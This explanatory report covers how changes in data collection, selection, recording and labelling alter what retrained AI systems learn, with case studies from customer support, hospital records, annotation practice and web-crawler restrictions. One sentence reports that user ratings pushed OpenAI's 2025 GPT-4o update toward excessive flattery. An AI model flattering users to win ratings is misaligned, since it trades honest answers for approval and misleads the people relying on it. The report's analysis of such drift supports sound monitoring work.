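# Drift in the data collection behind deployed AI systems, and how it changes what they learn

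## How collected data reach a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. In the simplest arrangement, engineers gather the examples once, train the model and release it. Many operators of systems such as chatbots, fraud filters and hospital warning systems now keep gathering data during use (sensor readings, records, labels, user ratings, the system's own past outputs) and retrain the model on them. Retraining updates the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Some operators retrain once a year, others several times a day.

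The data collection pipeline is the series of steps that turns events in the world into training data. A change to any step changes the examples a model learns from, which can change how the model behaves even if the world has stayed the same and nobody wanted new behaviour. The effects can be ethical as well as technical. A system that treated groups fairly, answered honestly or respected privacy at release may stop doing so after a few updates.

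### From a conversation to a training example

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at Airbnb that helps human support agents answer customers. When a customer writes in, the software searches the company's policies and help articles for relevant passages, and a large language model (a model that produces text) drafts two replies. The agent picks one, edits it or writes another. The agent also notes which draft was better, whether it was usable and why, whether the passages were relevant, and what information was missing. In a pilot, 40 agents annotated more than 5,000 cases. Updating the models with these annotations took weeks, compared with three months under the older procedure.

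The source of the data is the customers and their problems, and the company's own documents. Recording turns some of this into stored fields, such as the text of the conversation or the status of a booking. The model cannot learn from anything that isn't recorded. The Airbnb pilot covered English-language support on a messaging channel where customers expect an answer within hours, so its data included nothing from customers who used live chat or wrote in Portuguese.

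Filters determine which collected records are used for training. Airbnb's pipeline applied rules, such as a minimum review score, and then used a language model to screen the annotations. The screening removed 14.3% of the examples meant for the document-search models and 34.5% of those meant for the model that writes replies. Such filters affect how the trained model behaves. When the team trained the reply-writing model on examples where agents had clearly preferred one draft, it scored 0.766 for helpfulness and 0.109 for citation, which measures overlap with the references a human would cite. When they also required that the agent had adopted the reply, helpfulness fell to 0.718 and citation rose to 0.137.

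Labelling or scoring adds to each example what the model should learn from it: a correct answer, a preference between two drafts, or a number. A reward signal is a number that scores the model's output and that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. Small details of procedure, such as timing, can affect the quality of annotations. Zhao and colleagues had agents use the same tool to flag missing information either during a case or after it. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the annotations made during a case and 63.9% of those made afterwards. Timing made almost no difference for the other three kinds of annotation.

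Engineers then mix the new examples with older ones in adjustable proportions. The Airbnb team used equal parts of each for the reply-writing model. In their tests, using a mixture instead of new data alone improved the precision of document search by 8% on historical cases and 4% on recent ones.

The last steps are retraining and release. Before a full release, a careful operator tests the updated model and then gives it a small share of real traffic, which is called a canary release. If something goes wrong, a rollback withdraws the update and restores the previous version. Testing can miss a distortion that is present in both the training and evaluation data. Zhao and colleagues followed good practice by splitting their annotations by time, with 90% for training and 10% for evaluation, but the same agents produced both portions through the same interface. Once released, the new model drafts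 the replies that agents will judge next. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

### Drift in the world and drift in the collection

Statisticians classify changes in data by their form. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs (customers' messages, say), while the right output Y for each input stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the true relationship between inputs and right outputs. *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on drift detection, calls the first virtual drift and the second real drift. It recommends retraining for real drift but reweighting the data or collecting more for virtual drift, where retraining wastes labels and can make the model's stated probabilities less reliable.

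Neither term identifies the source of the change. World drift is a change over time in the people, events or relationships that the data describe. Collection drift is a change over time in how people or machines gather, record, select, label or score the data, whether or not the world has changed. The term "collection drift" was coined for this report, but practitioners are familiar with the distinction. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) lists changing real-world conditions and changes in data collection and processing as separate reasons why a deployed model degrades.

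The two distinctions cut across each other, as a support assistant can illustrate:

| What differs in the data | The world changed | Only the collection changed |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | A storm brings a flood of questions about cancelled trips | The company starts logging phone calls as well as chats |
| The output attached to a given input | The company shortens its refund period, so the old answer is now wrong | New grading instructions mark down an answer that is still right |

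In the bottom right-hand cell, the true relationship has not changed, so there is no concept drift, but the data look exactly as if there were. A team that responds by retraining, the usual remedy, will teach the model the graders' mistake.

A well-known hospital case is an example of change in the world rather than in data collection. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used program that scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the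 University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

Wong and colleagues attribute the rise in alerts to the hospitals' cancellation of elective surgery, which left a sicker population in the beds. An unchanged model would raise more alerts on such patients. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, also attribute the rise to a dramatic shift in patients' characteristics and symptoms, and add that the shift disrupted the model's performance. That goes further than the original evidence, since Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. COVID-19 may also have changed what a given set of vital signs meant, which would be concept drift on top of covariate shift, but a count of alerts cannot show whether it did. Wong and colleagues also did not examine whether wards had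 begun charting patients differently. The case counts as world drift because the patient population changed so much, although no one ruled out the other explanations.

Real causes often combine world drift and collection drift. Davis and colleagues attribute drift in medical models to changes in clinical practice, patient populations and information systems. A new patient population is world drift, and a new information system is collection drift. A change in clinical practice can be both, because doctors who start ordering a blood test more often change both the care and the record of it.

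### How selection reshapes the data

Selection can turn the picture upside down without altering a single record. Let P_t(x, y) be how common a case with input x and output y is in the world at time t. Let s_t(x, y) be the chance that such a case gets into the data, and D_t(x, y) how common it is in the data that reach the model. Then

D_t(x, y) ∝ s_t(x, y) · P_t(x, y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the overall chance of selection makes the frequencies add up to one. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, derive this relation from Bayes' rule for a single biased sample. The subscript t adds only that both factors can move over time. World drift moves P_t, and a change in selection moves s_t. The training data show only the product.

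A lot depends on what drives the selection. If the chance of entering the data depends on the input alone, it cancels out when one compares different outputs for the same input. The data then over-represent some kinds of question, but the relation between question and answer survives. If the chance depends on the output as well, it does not cancel:

D_t(y | x) = s_t(x, y) · P_t(y | x) / Σ s_t(x, y′) · P_t(y′ | x)

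with the sum running over all possible outputs y′. A change in s_t can now alter the apparent relationship between input and output while the true one stands still.

The formula assumes that every selected case is recorded with x and y unchanged. A change in measurement alters x, as when a field switches from feet to yards (Shergadwala and colleagues' example) or a logging tool begins to cut off long messages. A change in labelling alters y, as when new instructions turn "acceptable" into "unhelpful". Some cases are then recorded wrongly, while others are missing, and D_t counts cases as they were recorded. When a hospital moves to a new record system, all of these problems can occur in the same week.

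Selection can strongly affect the ratings a company collects. In an invented example, a support assistant handles 1,000 conversations, and 800 of them satisfy the user. If 5% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied users press the rating button, the company collects 40 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, so 40% are positive. The company then redesigns the button so that 15% of both groups press it. With the same users and the same replies, it now collects 120 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so 80% are positive.

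Anyone reading the ratings alone would conclude that satisfaction had doubled. The old ratings were no more reliable, because very different combinations of satisfaction and response rates could have produced them. If only 400 users had been satisfied and 600 dissatisfied, and 10% of each group had pressed the button, there would also have been 40 positive ratings and 60 negative.

The standard correction weights each example by the inverse of its chance of selection. Under the old button, each positive rating would count 20 times and each negative one 3⅓ times, which recovers the true 800 and 200. Cortes and colleagues show that the method is exact when the selection chances are known and every kind of case has some chance of being selected. When selection depends only on the input, a team can estimate those chances by comparing the selected cases with the full log. Here the chances depend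 on satisfaction, which is unknown for users who gave no rating. Zhao and colleagues list correcting this bias in optional feedback as future work.

Real users rarely press rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and an in-house coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 turns, or 0.6%. With so few ratings, a modest change in who gives them can change the totals substantially. The design of the interface could cause such a change. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, surveyed 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features and sorted their designs along 16 dimensions, including button placement and wording. They write that the interface "is not a neutral conduit", based on earlier research into how design influences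 people's choices. They also point to OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, in which user ratings contributed to excessive flattery.

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude are a real but much messier counterpart to the button example. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The positive share fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 72.8% that December, then rose to 83.7% by October 2025. Anthropic released new models in that period, so better answers are an obvious possible explanation for the rise. But users chose whether to leave ratings, and the mix of users who did may have changed. The same data also showed growing signs of vulnerability among users, for which the paper leaves open three explanations: users' lives had become harder, users had become readier to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable users had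 begun to leave ratings. The paper also suggests how better models could change the sample. As basic failures become rarer, fewer people press the button to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the rated interactions. In the formula, the model's improvement would then change s_t.

### Three routes to changed behaviour

A change in the data can alter what a system does by three routes, and only retraining changes what the model has learned.

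A frozen model's behaviour can change when its inputs change, and it returns to normal once the inputs do. For example, if the booking-status field in the support assistant's input started to arrive blank, the assistant would ask every customer for a reservation number, even though its parameters had not changed. Shergadwala and colleagues point out that machine-learning models tolerate unexpected inputs better than ordinary software does, which is useful but also means that they keep producing predictions from corrupted data. The sepsis alerts also changed because of the model's inputs, but in that case the data were sound and the patients were different.

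Changed data can also reach a model through the documents it looks up. Airbnb's assistant drafts its replies from documents it retrieves when answering, and a company can edit such documents at any time. If someone restores an outdated refund policy to the collection, the assistant can start quoting it the same day. Correcting the document is again a quick fix.

Retraining on altered data is different because it changes the model's parameters. If the redesigned rating button has biased the reward signal, restoring the old button will not undo what the model has already learned. The operator has to roll back to an earlier version or retrain on corrected data. Even then, the problem may return, because the distorted examples are still in the archive and the mixing step will draw on them in later rounds unless someone removes them.

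An error that reaches a model through one route can later reach it through another. If a model writes drafts from an outdated policy document, hurried agents may accept some of them, and the accepted drafts become training examples. Correcting the document is enough before the next retraining, but it may not be afterward, because the model may have learned the error from those examples.

### Why upstream changes arrive unannounced

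In ordinary software, a program declares which version of each component it needs, and a component that changes gets a new version number. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) treat the data of an AI system as part of its software supply chain, meaning all the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves what the finished system consists of. They argue that this versioning practice fails at the first layer, data acquisition. A web crawl, a purchased data feed or another department's database can change its availability, format or content "without any corresponding version event" in the pipeline that depends on it. A vendor may clean its data differently, a database migration may give a field a new meaning, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, while the files keep arriving under the same names.

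The makeup of a training set can change even when the source and the training code do not. It also depends on the pipeline's configuration, such as the rules for routing records and the policy for retrying failed transfers. If an engineer cuts the number of retries to save money, records from the slowest regional server may go missing. Human labelling has the same weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a labelled dataset depends on its instructions, the pool of annotators and the policy for settling disagreements. The instructions are the easiest of these to track with version numbers, but a contractor can replace half its annotators without changing the instructions.

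A mismatched component in conventional software usually causes an error message or a crash, but an AI system carries on and returns plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical document-based assistant whose replies get worse over two weeks in which its operators rebuild the search index, tighten a safety filter and edit the standing instructions. The dashboards show normal speed and error rates. To find the cause, the operators would need a record of which component versions produced each reply, and a baseline of earlier data or measured behaviour for comparison. According to the paper, mainstream systems for serving AI models provide neither.

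Tools such as DVC and lakeFS partly address this problem by storing a fixed snapshot of a dataset, so that a team can identify the exact data a training run used. Comparing snapshots can show that the data of March differ from those of February, but not why, unless the pipeline also recorded its own settings and the state of the source at the time. How often silent changes of this kind occur is unknown. Cesarano and Monperrus measured the size of a typical set of AI software (48 open-source projects that pull in 11,508 further packages), not the rate at which its data sources shift. Such changes can be routine. In the rating-button example, the web designers would have logged a change to a page layout, and the training team would have received a file with the same columns as before and 50 more rows.

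## Changes in how data are recorded and labelled

The redesigned rating button changed which conversations reached the training file, but not what each rating meant. Data can also drift when every case still arrives but the numbers or answers attached to it have changed. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (Kramer, Restat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an eye-tracking experiment. A device records the horizontal and vertical position of each fixation, the point on the screen where a participant's gaze rests. A pipeline then cleans the readings, for instance by flagging positions outside a permitted range.

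Suppose the laboratory replaces the screen used for eye tracking. In the example data, horizontal positions shift from around 300 to around 1,400 and vertical positions from about 140 to about 950, although the participants look at things just as they did before. The pipeline keeps running, but its limits were set for the old screen, so it can reject good readings and accept bad ones. Kramer and colleagues call this a semantic change. In their other scenario, an update to the eye tracker renames the field Fixation-X to Fixation-Screen-X. This is a structural change, and the pipeline breaks because it looks for a field that no longer exists.

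The break is easier to deal with than the new screen, because only the break triggers an error message. An engineer who gets the message can find the new name and repair the pipeline, perhaps the same day.

Whether a change breaks anything also depends on the software that receives the data. Real records have gaps, so many pipelines fill them automatically. Such a pipeline may treat a renamed field as missing and insert an average or the last known value. A program that expects dates as day, month and year will probably reject a count of seconds since 1970, but a weight field will accept pounds in place of kilograms.

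Let z be the true state of a case and r_t the recording rule at time t, which covers the instrument, units, field names and any preprocessing. The model receives x = r_t(z). If r_t changes, x changes even though z does not.

### A hospital replaces its record system

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how much changes in record-keeping can degrade a model's predictions. They used MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. The public version hides the dates, but the team obtained permission to see each patient's year of care. They selected 21,877 first stays of at least 36 hours. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three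 days.

In 2008 the hospital switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision, which gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from code 211 to code 220045. In the simplest version of the data, each code had its own column, so column 211 went empty and column 220045, which had no earlier data, began to fill. The pipeline kept running because it was designed to handle missing values. It carried the last value forward and recorded whether the measurement had been taken that hour and how long ago the previous one was. In the inputs to a model trained on CareVue records, a patient from 2009 therefore appeared to have had no heart rate measurements.

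The team scored the models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, so a fall of 0.29 means that the model ranks 29 fewer of every 100 such pairs correctly. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a model that started to score every patient too high, in the same order as before, would keep its AUROC but set off too many alarms.

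For the main results, the team retrained each model every year on all earlier years and tested it on the next one, so the model tested on 2006 data was trained on data from 2001 to 2005. They did this with the separate codes and again after a repair, in which experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts and converted the values to common units. For example, they grouped codes 211 and 220045 under "heart rate". The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year.

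| Model | Death, separate codes | Death, grouped codes | Long stay, separate codes | Long stay, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | no fall |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for data with gaps) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | no fall |

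The repair is also the best evidence that most of the fall came from changes in recording. Patients and treatments changed between 2003 and 2012 too, which could have hurt the models. But the grouped data describe the same patients and the same deaths, and with them the random forest lost 0.06 instead of 0.29. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of recording changes, because grouping also pooled different ways of measuring one quantity (three kinds of glucose test, for example) and left fewer gaps. Repairs that took less work did worse. Compressing the columns statistically did not help, and automatically grouping codes by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models.

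Each test ran a finished model on the following year's records, so the fall of 0.29 reflects old parameters applied to new inputs rather than a model learning something wrong. *Rethinking clinical prediction*, the team's earlier paper (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), included random forests trained once, on data from 2001 and 2002, and never updated. It reported falls of 0.3 for death and 0.15 for long stays on data from ten years later.

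The 2019 study retrained its models every year, but most failed to recover quickly even after records from the new system had entered their training data. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

A standard test, which shuffles the years and splits the patients at random, would have missed all this. When Nestor and colleagues ran such a test, the random forest scored 0.82 on the separate codes, against an average of 0.76 when it had to predict forward in time. Shuffling puts both systems' codes into the training data, which no hospital could have done in 2007. The damage may also have been uneven, as GRU-D's predictions of death deteriorated faster for patients on Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, than for patients with private insurance. Results for the smaller insurance groups were erratic, so this is a reason to check such groups, not a reliable measure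 of the disparity.

### Newer cases: diagnosis codes and blood tests

Grouping by meaning works well when a new code is just another name for the same measurement, but diagnosis codes are harder to group. In 2015 US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied the effect in MIMIC-IV, a successor dataset from the same hospital, with 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019. They trained a separate model on each year's data to predict death in hospital from patients' characteristics and codes, then tested every model on every year.

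On almost every measure, models did best on years that used the same coding scheme as their training data, even though the team had mapped both sets of codes to common chapters, such as "diseases of the circulatory system". After the switch, cardiovascular procedures became rarer in the data and imaging became more common, probably because some procedures are filed under different chapters in the new scheme. The share of patients who died stayed stable.

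Fernández-Narro and colleagues also found that the link between some chapters and death had changed. They call this a genuine concept shift, but it may not be one, because if a chapter now covers a different set of patients, its link with death will change even if each disease is as dangerous as before. Changes in care over the twelve years could also have contributed. The timing is imprecise because the public data give only a three-year window for each admission, and the assigned year can be off by one. The authors warn that this may make the break look sharper than it was, although their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with three-year groups.

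Some instrument changes do no visible harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. In February 2015, two of the hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The study detected no shift. Its method compared a classifier's outputs for patients before and after the upgrade, so it would have missed a change in troponin values that barely affected the predictions. Such a small effect is quite possible, because the underlying model used 91 features.

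At another of the hospitals, the number of tests changed for BNP, a marker of heart strain, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting. This time the team found shifts, and the model's performance fell in several groups of patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases. It fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. The reported margins of error come from training the model five times, so they do not cover chance variation in which patients were in a small group. Still, the contrast with troponin suggests that how often doctors order a test can matter more to a model than how the laboratory performs it.

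Moving a model from archived records to live ones can also change its inputs, even within one hospital. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports carefully matching each field in the historical data to a field in the live record system, but the distributions of some inputs still differed once the model was in use.

### Notes written by AI

A more recent change in medical recording is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. These drafts are worded differently from doctors' own notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed off, and found that clinicians consistently replaced everyday phrases with clinical terms. The wording of the final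 record therefore depends on how thoroughly doctors edit. If they edited less, because they were busier or trusted the drafts more, "high blood pressure" would start to replace "hypertension" in the records, and a program that searches notes for the clinical term would count fewer cases.

AI scribes may also change what gets written down. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis*, a study of notes for 20,302 adults found that AI scribes documented more neuropsychiatric symptoms than human note-takers did, while clinicians who used them were less likely to diagnose or treat depression. If the scribes cause these differences, rather than the kind of clinician who adopts them, the same patient would have more symptoms in the notes and a lower chance of being labelled as depressed. A model trained on those notes to predict depression would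 learn to give symptoms too little weight.

Financial incentives can shift the codes in the opposite direction. *Policy brief*, a December 2025 article on scribes and billing, describes vendors who now sell these tools partly on their ability to support more intensive coding, which raises a hospital's revenue. Patients' records would then show more severe illness even if their health had not changed.

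Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI-written text in medical records affects other language models that read them. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 admissions from MIMIC-III. Seven models then used the records to write the account of the hospital stay that goes into a discharge summary. When the insertions made up a quarter of the record, all seven models scored slightly lower on a standard measure of word overlap with the doctor's own account, with drops of 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points. Copied human text and boilerplate of the same length did little harm. Human notes that an AI had only reworded also did little harm, so the problem lay in the content of the summaries.

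In a second experiment, the team added a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as a possibility. The main reading model included it in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model almost always kept the hedge. Overall quality scores did not change detectably, so a routine check would have missed the errors. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged that only 14 of the insertions were truly unsupported, but 7 of those 14 still appeared in the summaries. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their results concern only models that read altered records. The AI text was also synthetic and was added to notes that predate such tools.

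### Retraining on altered records

What a model learns from altered records depends on whether it can tell old records from new. Suppose a clinic switches its weight field from kilograms to pounds without renaming it. A value of 100 now describes either a heavy adult or, at 45 kg, a very light one. Let a be the share of records reading 100 that date from before the switch. A model trained on the whole archive learns

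D(y | x = 100) = a · P(y | 100 kg) + (1 − a) · P(y | 45 kg)

which is right for neither patient. As new records accumulate, a shrinks and the answer slides from one to the other. Adding a column that states the unit, or converting the old values, removes the problem.

The hospital's new codes created the opposite problem. Codes 211 and 220045 both meant heart rate, but they were stored in separate columns, and the model treated them as unrelated. What it had learned about heart rate from seven years of CareVue data did not carry over to the new column, so it had to learn that column from the few MetaVision records available. Training only on recent data avoids keeping obsolete columns, but it discards the older records and doesn't help in the first months after a switch. Nestor and colleagues found that models trained on only the previous year's data also had an abrupt drop in performance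 at the changeover.

Even a well-meant change to preprocessing can make a retrained model fail on test cases that the original model got right. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, call these cases regression faults. They trained pairs of models, an original and an update, on four public datasets about bank marketing, incomes, hospital readmissions and credit-card defaults. In their pipeline drift scenario, the update learned from the same samples and features as the original. The only planned difference was a set of order-preserving transformations of the numerical features before training.

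A transformation that keeps every value in order can still change a prediction. In an invented example, a nearest-neighbour model classifies a customer by copying the outcome of the most similar past customer. A new customer earns $40,000. One past customer earned $20,000 and defaulted, and another earned $70,000 and repaid. In dollars, the new customer is $20,000 from the one who defaulted and $30,000 from the one who repaid, so the model predicts default. If the team switches to the logarithm of income, similarity depends on ratios instead of differences. The new customer earns 2 times as much as the one who defaulted, while the one who repaid earned 1.75 times as much as the new customer, so the closest match is now the one who repaid and the model predicts repayment.

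Srinivasan and Raphael's paper is about finding regression faults with less manual checking. Checking a prediction against the truth can take a doctor 10 to 15 minutes, so their method ranks test cases to put the likely faults first. They score each ranking by APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which approaches 1 when the faults come early and is about 0.5 when the order is random. In the pipeline-drift scenario, their method scored between 0.82 and 0.999 across 20 combinations of dataset and model type. Averaged over all their scenarios, the most useful clue was movement of the decision boundary, the line at which a model's answer switches from no to yes. The paper does not report the number of faults in each scenario. Across all four scenarios, some of which involved new data, the average fault rate ranged from 3.6% of cases on the bank data to 14.0% on the credit-card data.

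The paper attributes the faults in this scenario solely to the preprocessing, which is probably too strong. The researchers held back a fifth of the update's training data to tune the ranking, so the updated model learned from fewer examples than the original. A decision tree splits data only by whether a value lies above or below a cut, and an order-preserving transformation leaves all the same cuts available, yet the trees produced faults too. The smaller training set is the likelier cause of those faults. A count of regression faults also leaves out the cases that the update newly gets right, so overall accuracy may not have fallen, though the update could still wrongly reject a customer whom the old model would have approved.

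### Annotation drift

Labels can drift, as measurements can. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) interviewed 42 practitioners for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* and use the term "annotation drift" for changes over time in how people label data. One interviewee had seen it happen as new team members replaced old ones. Three described changes to the labelling procedure that shifted the data drastically, and one of them lost a lot of training data because nobody had worked out how to convert labels from the old standard to the new. Another interviewee noted that people judge the same thing differently, so a temperature that one person calls hot is mild to someone else. The interviews show that annotation drift happens in working systems, but they cannot show how often.

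New annotators can change the labels because people often disagree about the same example. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) uses a dataset in which four or five people rated the sentiment of each sentence on a five-point scale, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. The paper treats each annotator as having their own P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the sentence. When raters are replaced, the average of these distributions changes. Some of the disagreement is predictable, since a model that also received details such as the rater's age and home region did much better than one that pooled everybody's labels.

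Revised guidelines change labels even when the annotators stay the same. *PrionNER* (2026) documents this for medical articles on prion diseases, in which two annotators marked terms by type. Under the first guideline they left "brain" unmarked, and under the final one they marked it as an anatomical location. They also began marking "died" and "death" as complications, and changed the label for several MRI settings from "imaging test" to "imaging sequence". The team resolved these differences before finalising the dataset. A company that retrains every week might not have time to do this, and its model would then learn from data in which "brain" is sometimes marked as a location and sometimes left unmarked.

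A single annotator can also drift. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 online workers each labelled 200 pictures in a row from a set of 10,000 small photographs. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) found that some workers' accuracy changed considerably within a session. One improved over the first pictures, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The authors picked this worker as an example because the drift was clear, so most workers were probably steadier.

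Annotators can be inconsistent without drifting. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a rhetorical habit in research papers on language technology, and had two annotators judge whether examples of the habit were annoying. The researchers slipped 80 repeats into each annotator's examples. The first annotator gave the same label again 61 times and the second 67 times. The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" nearly balanced, so they added noise without pushing the labels in one direction. The second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels did move between batches of recent papers. It was 5.6% in one batch and 10.0% in another labelled on a different day, and it was flat within each batch.

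The researchers had shown the examples in random order, so a day of stricter labelling affected all kinds of paper alike, and comparisons between them remained fairly reliable. Deployed systems rarely have this protection because their cases arrive in date order. An annotator who becomes stricter in June makes June's cases look worse than May's.

A new labelling tool can also change labels, for instance by changing when people annotate, which mattered at Airbnb. Côté and colleagues' interviewees recommend a standard procedure and clear guidelines for the people who collect data. These should help with turnover and differences of interpretation, but they cannot prevent drift when the guidelines themselves change.

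### From a moved label to a moved decision

In a hypothetical example, a support assistant decides which messages to pass to a human supervisor. It receives 100 messages a week, spread evenly in seriousness from 1 to 100. Annotators label each message "escalate" or "don't escalate", and the model learns from these labels. Under the old guideline, they label everything above 70 "escalate", or 30 messages a week. The company then rewrites the guideline to make it clearer, and annotators read the new wording as asking them to escalate everything above 50, while customers write the same messages as before.

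The labels change only for the 20 messages a week between 51 and 70. If the team retrains on new labels alone, the model's decision boundary drops from 70 to 50 at the next update, and supervisors receive 50 messages a week instead of 30.

Suppose instead that the team retrains every week on the whole archive, which held ten weeks of old labels when the guideline changed. After n weeks under the new guideline, the share of "escalate" labels among messages between 51 and 70 is

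n / (10 + n)

A flexible model learns this share as its estimated probability, and it escalates a message when the probability exceeds one half. For ten weeks the share is at or below one half, so the model escalates none of the messages in the band. In the eleventh week the share reaches 11/21, and the model starts to escalate the whole band at once. An engineer who looked for the cause among that week's changes would not find it, because the guideline changed more than two months earlier. A simpler model that had to fit one smooth curve to all the messages would shift its boundary gradually.

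Test results would mislead the team in the meantime. If the team checks the model against new labels, its accuracy drops from 100% to 80% in the first week, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Once the model adopts the new boundary, accuracy returns to 100%, and the dashboard shows an improvement just as supervisors' workload jumps by two-thirds. The change could also affect customers unevenly. If people writing in a second language sent most of the messages in the middle band, perhaps because they phrase complaints more bluntly, the assistant would begin to treat them differently from other customers.

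If the company had wanted more escalation, the system would be working as planned. To tell the two cases apart, the team can have annotators relabel a few hundred old messages under the new guideline before retraining. In this example, about a fifth of the labels would change, all in the same direction and all between 51 and 70.

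## Changes in outside sources, including deliberate tampering

Much of the training text for large language models comes from websites that other people run. Those people can withdraw, replace or tamper with their text, and they have no particular reason to tell the developer. Developers therefore often can't look up when their data changed, as a company can when it rewrites its own labelling guideline.

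### Websites that bar crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. A site owner can list unwanted crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, but the file does not block them. Many developers also use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes what it collects.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured the first big wave of restrictions. They studied about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training collections drawn from Common Crawl. The sample combined the domains that supplied the most text with 10,000 random ones. From the Internet Archive, they retrieved monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They listed crawlers run by AI developers and web archives,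 and counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt file barred at least one of them from the whole site.

The share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the three collections that came from restricted domains rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners bar those crawlers specifically. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore them. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025.

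None of this removed anything from the existing collections. C4, which dates from an April 2019 crawl, still contains the articles. The restrictions affect later collections, and they affect some developers more than others. Owners of C4's largest domains had barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text but Google's AI crawler from only 9.8%.

How common web crawler restrictions were in 2025 and 2026 depends heavily on which sites one counts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries, about 99% of which were missing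 from a standard list of popular sites.

| Sites | Date | Share with a restriction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | 2025 | 25.2% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Million most visited | 2025 | 10.6% bar OpenAI's training crawler | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Reputable news | 2025 | 60.0% bar at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
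| Misinformation | 2025 | 9.1% bar at least one AI crawler | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
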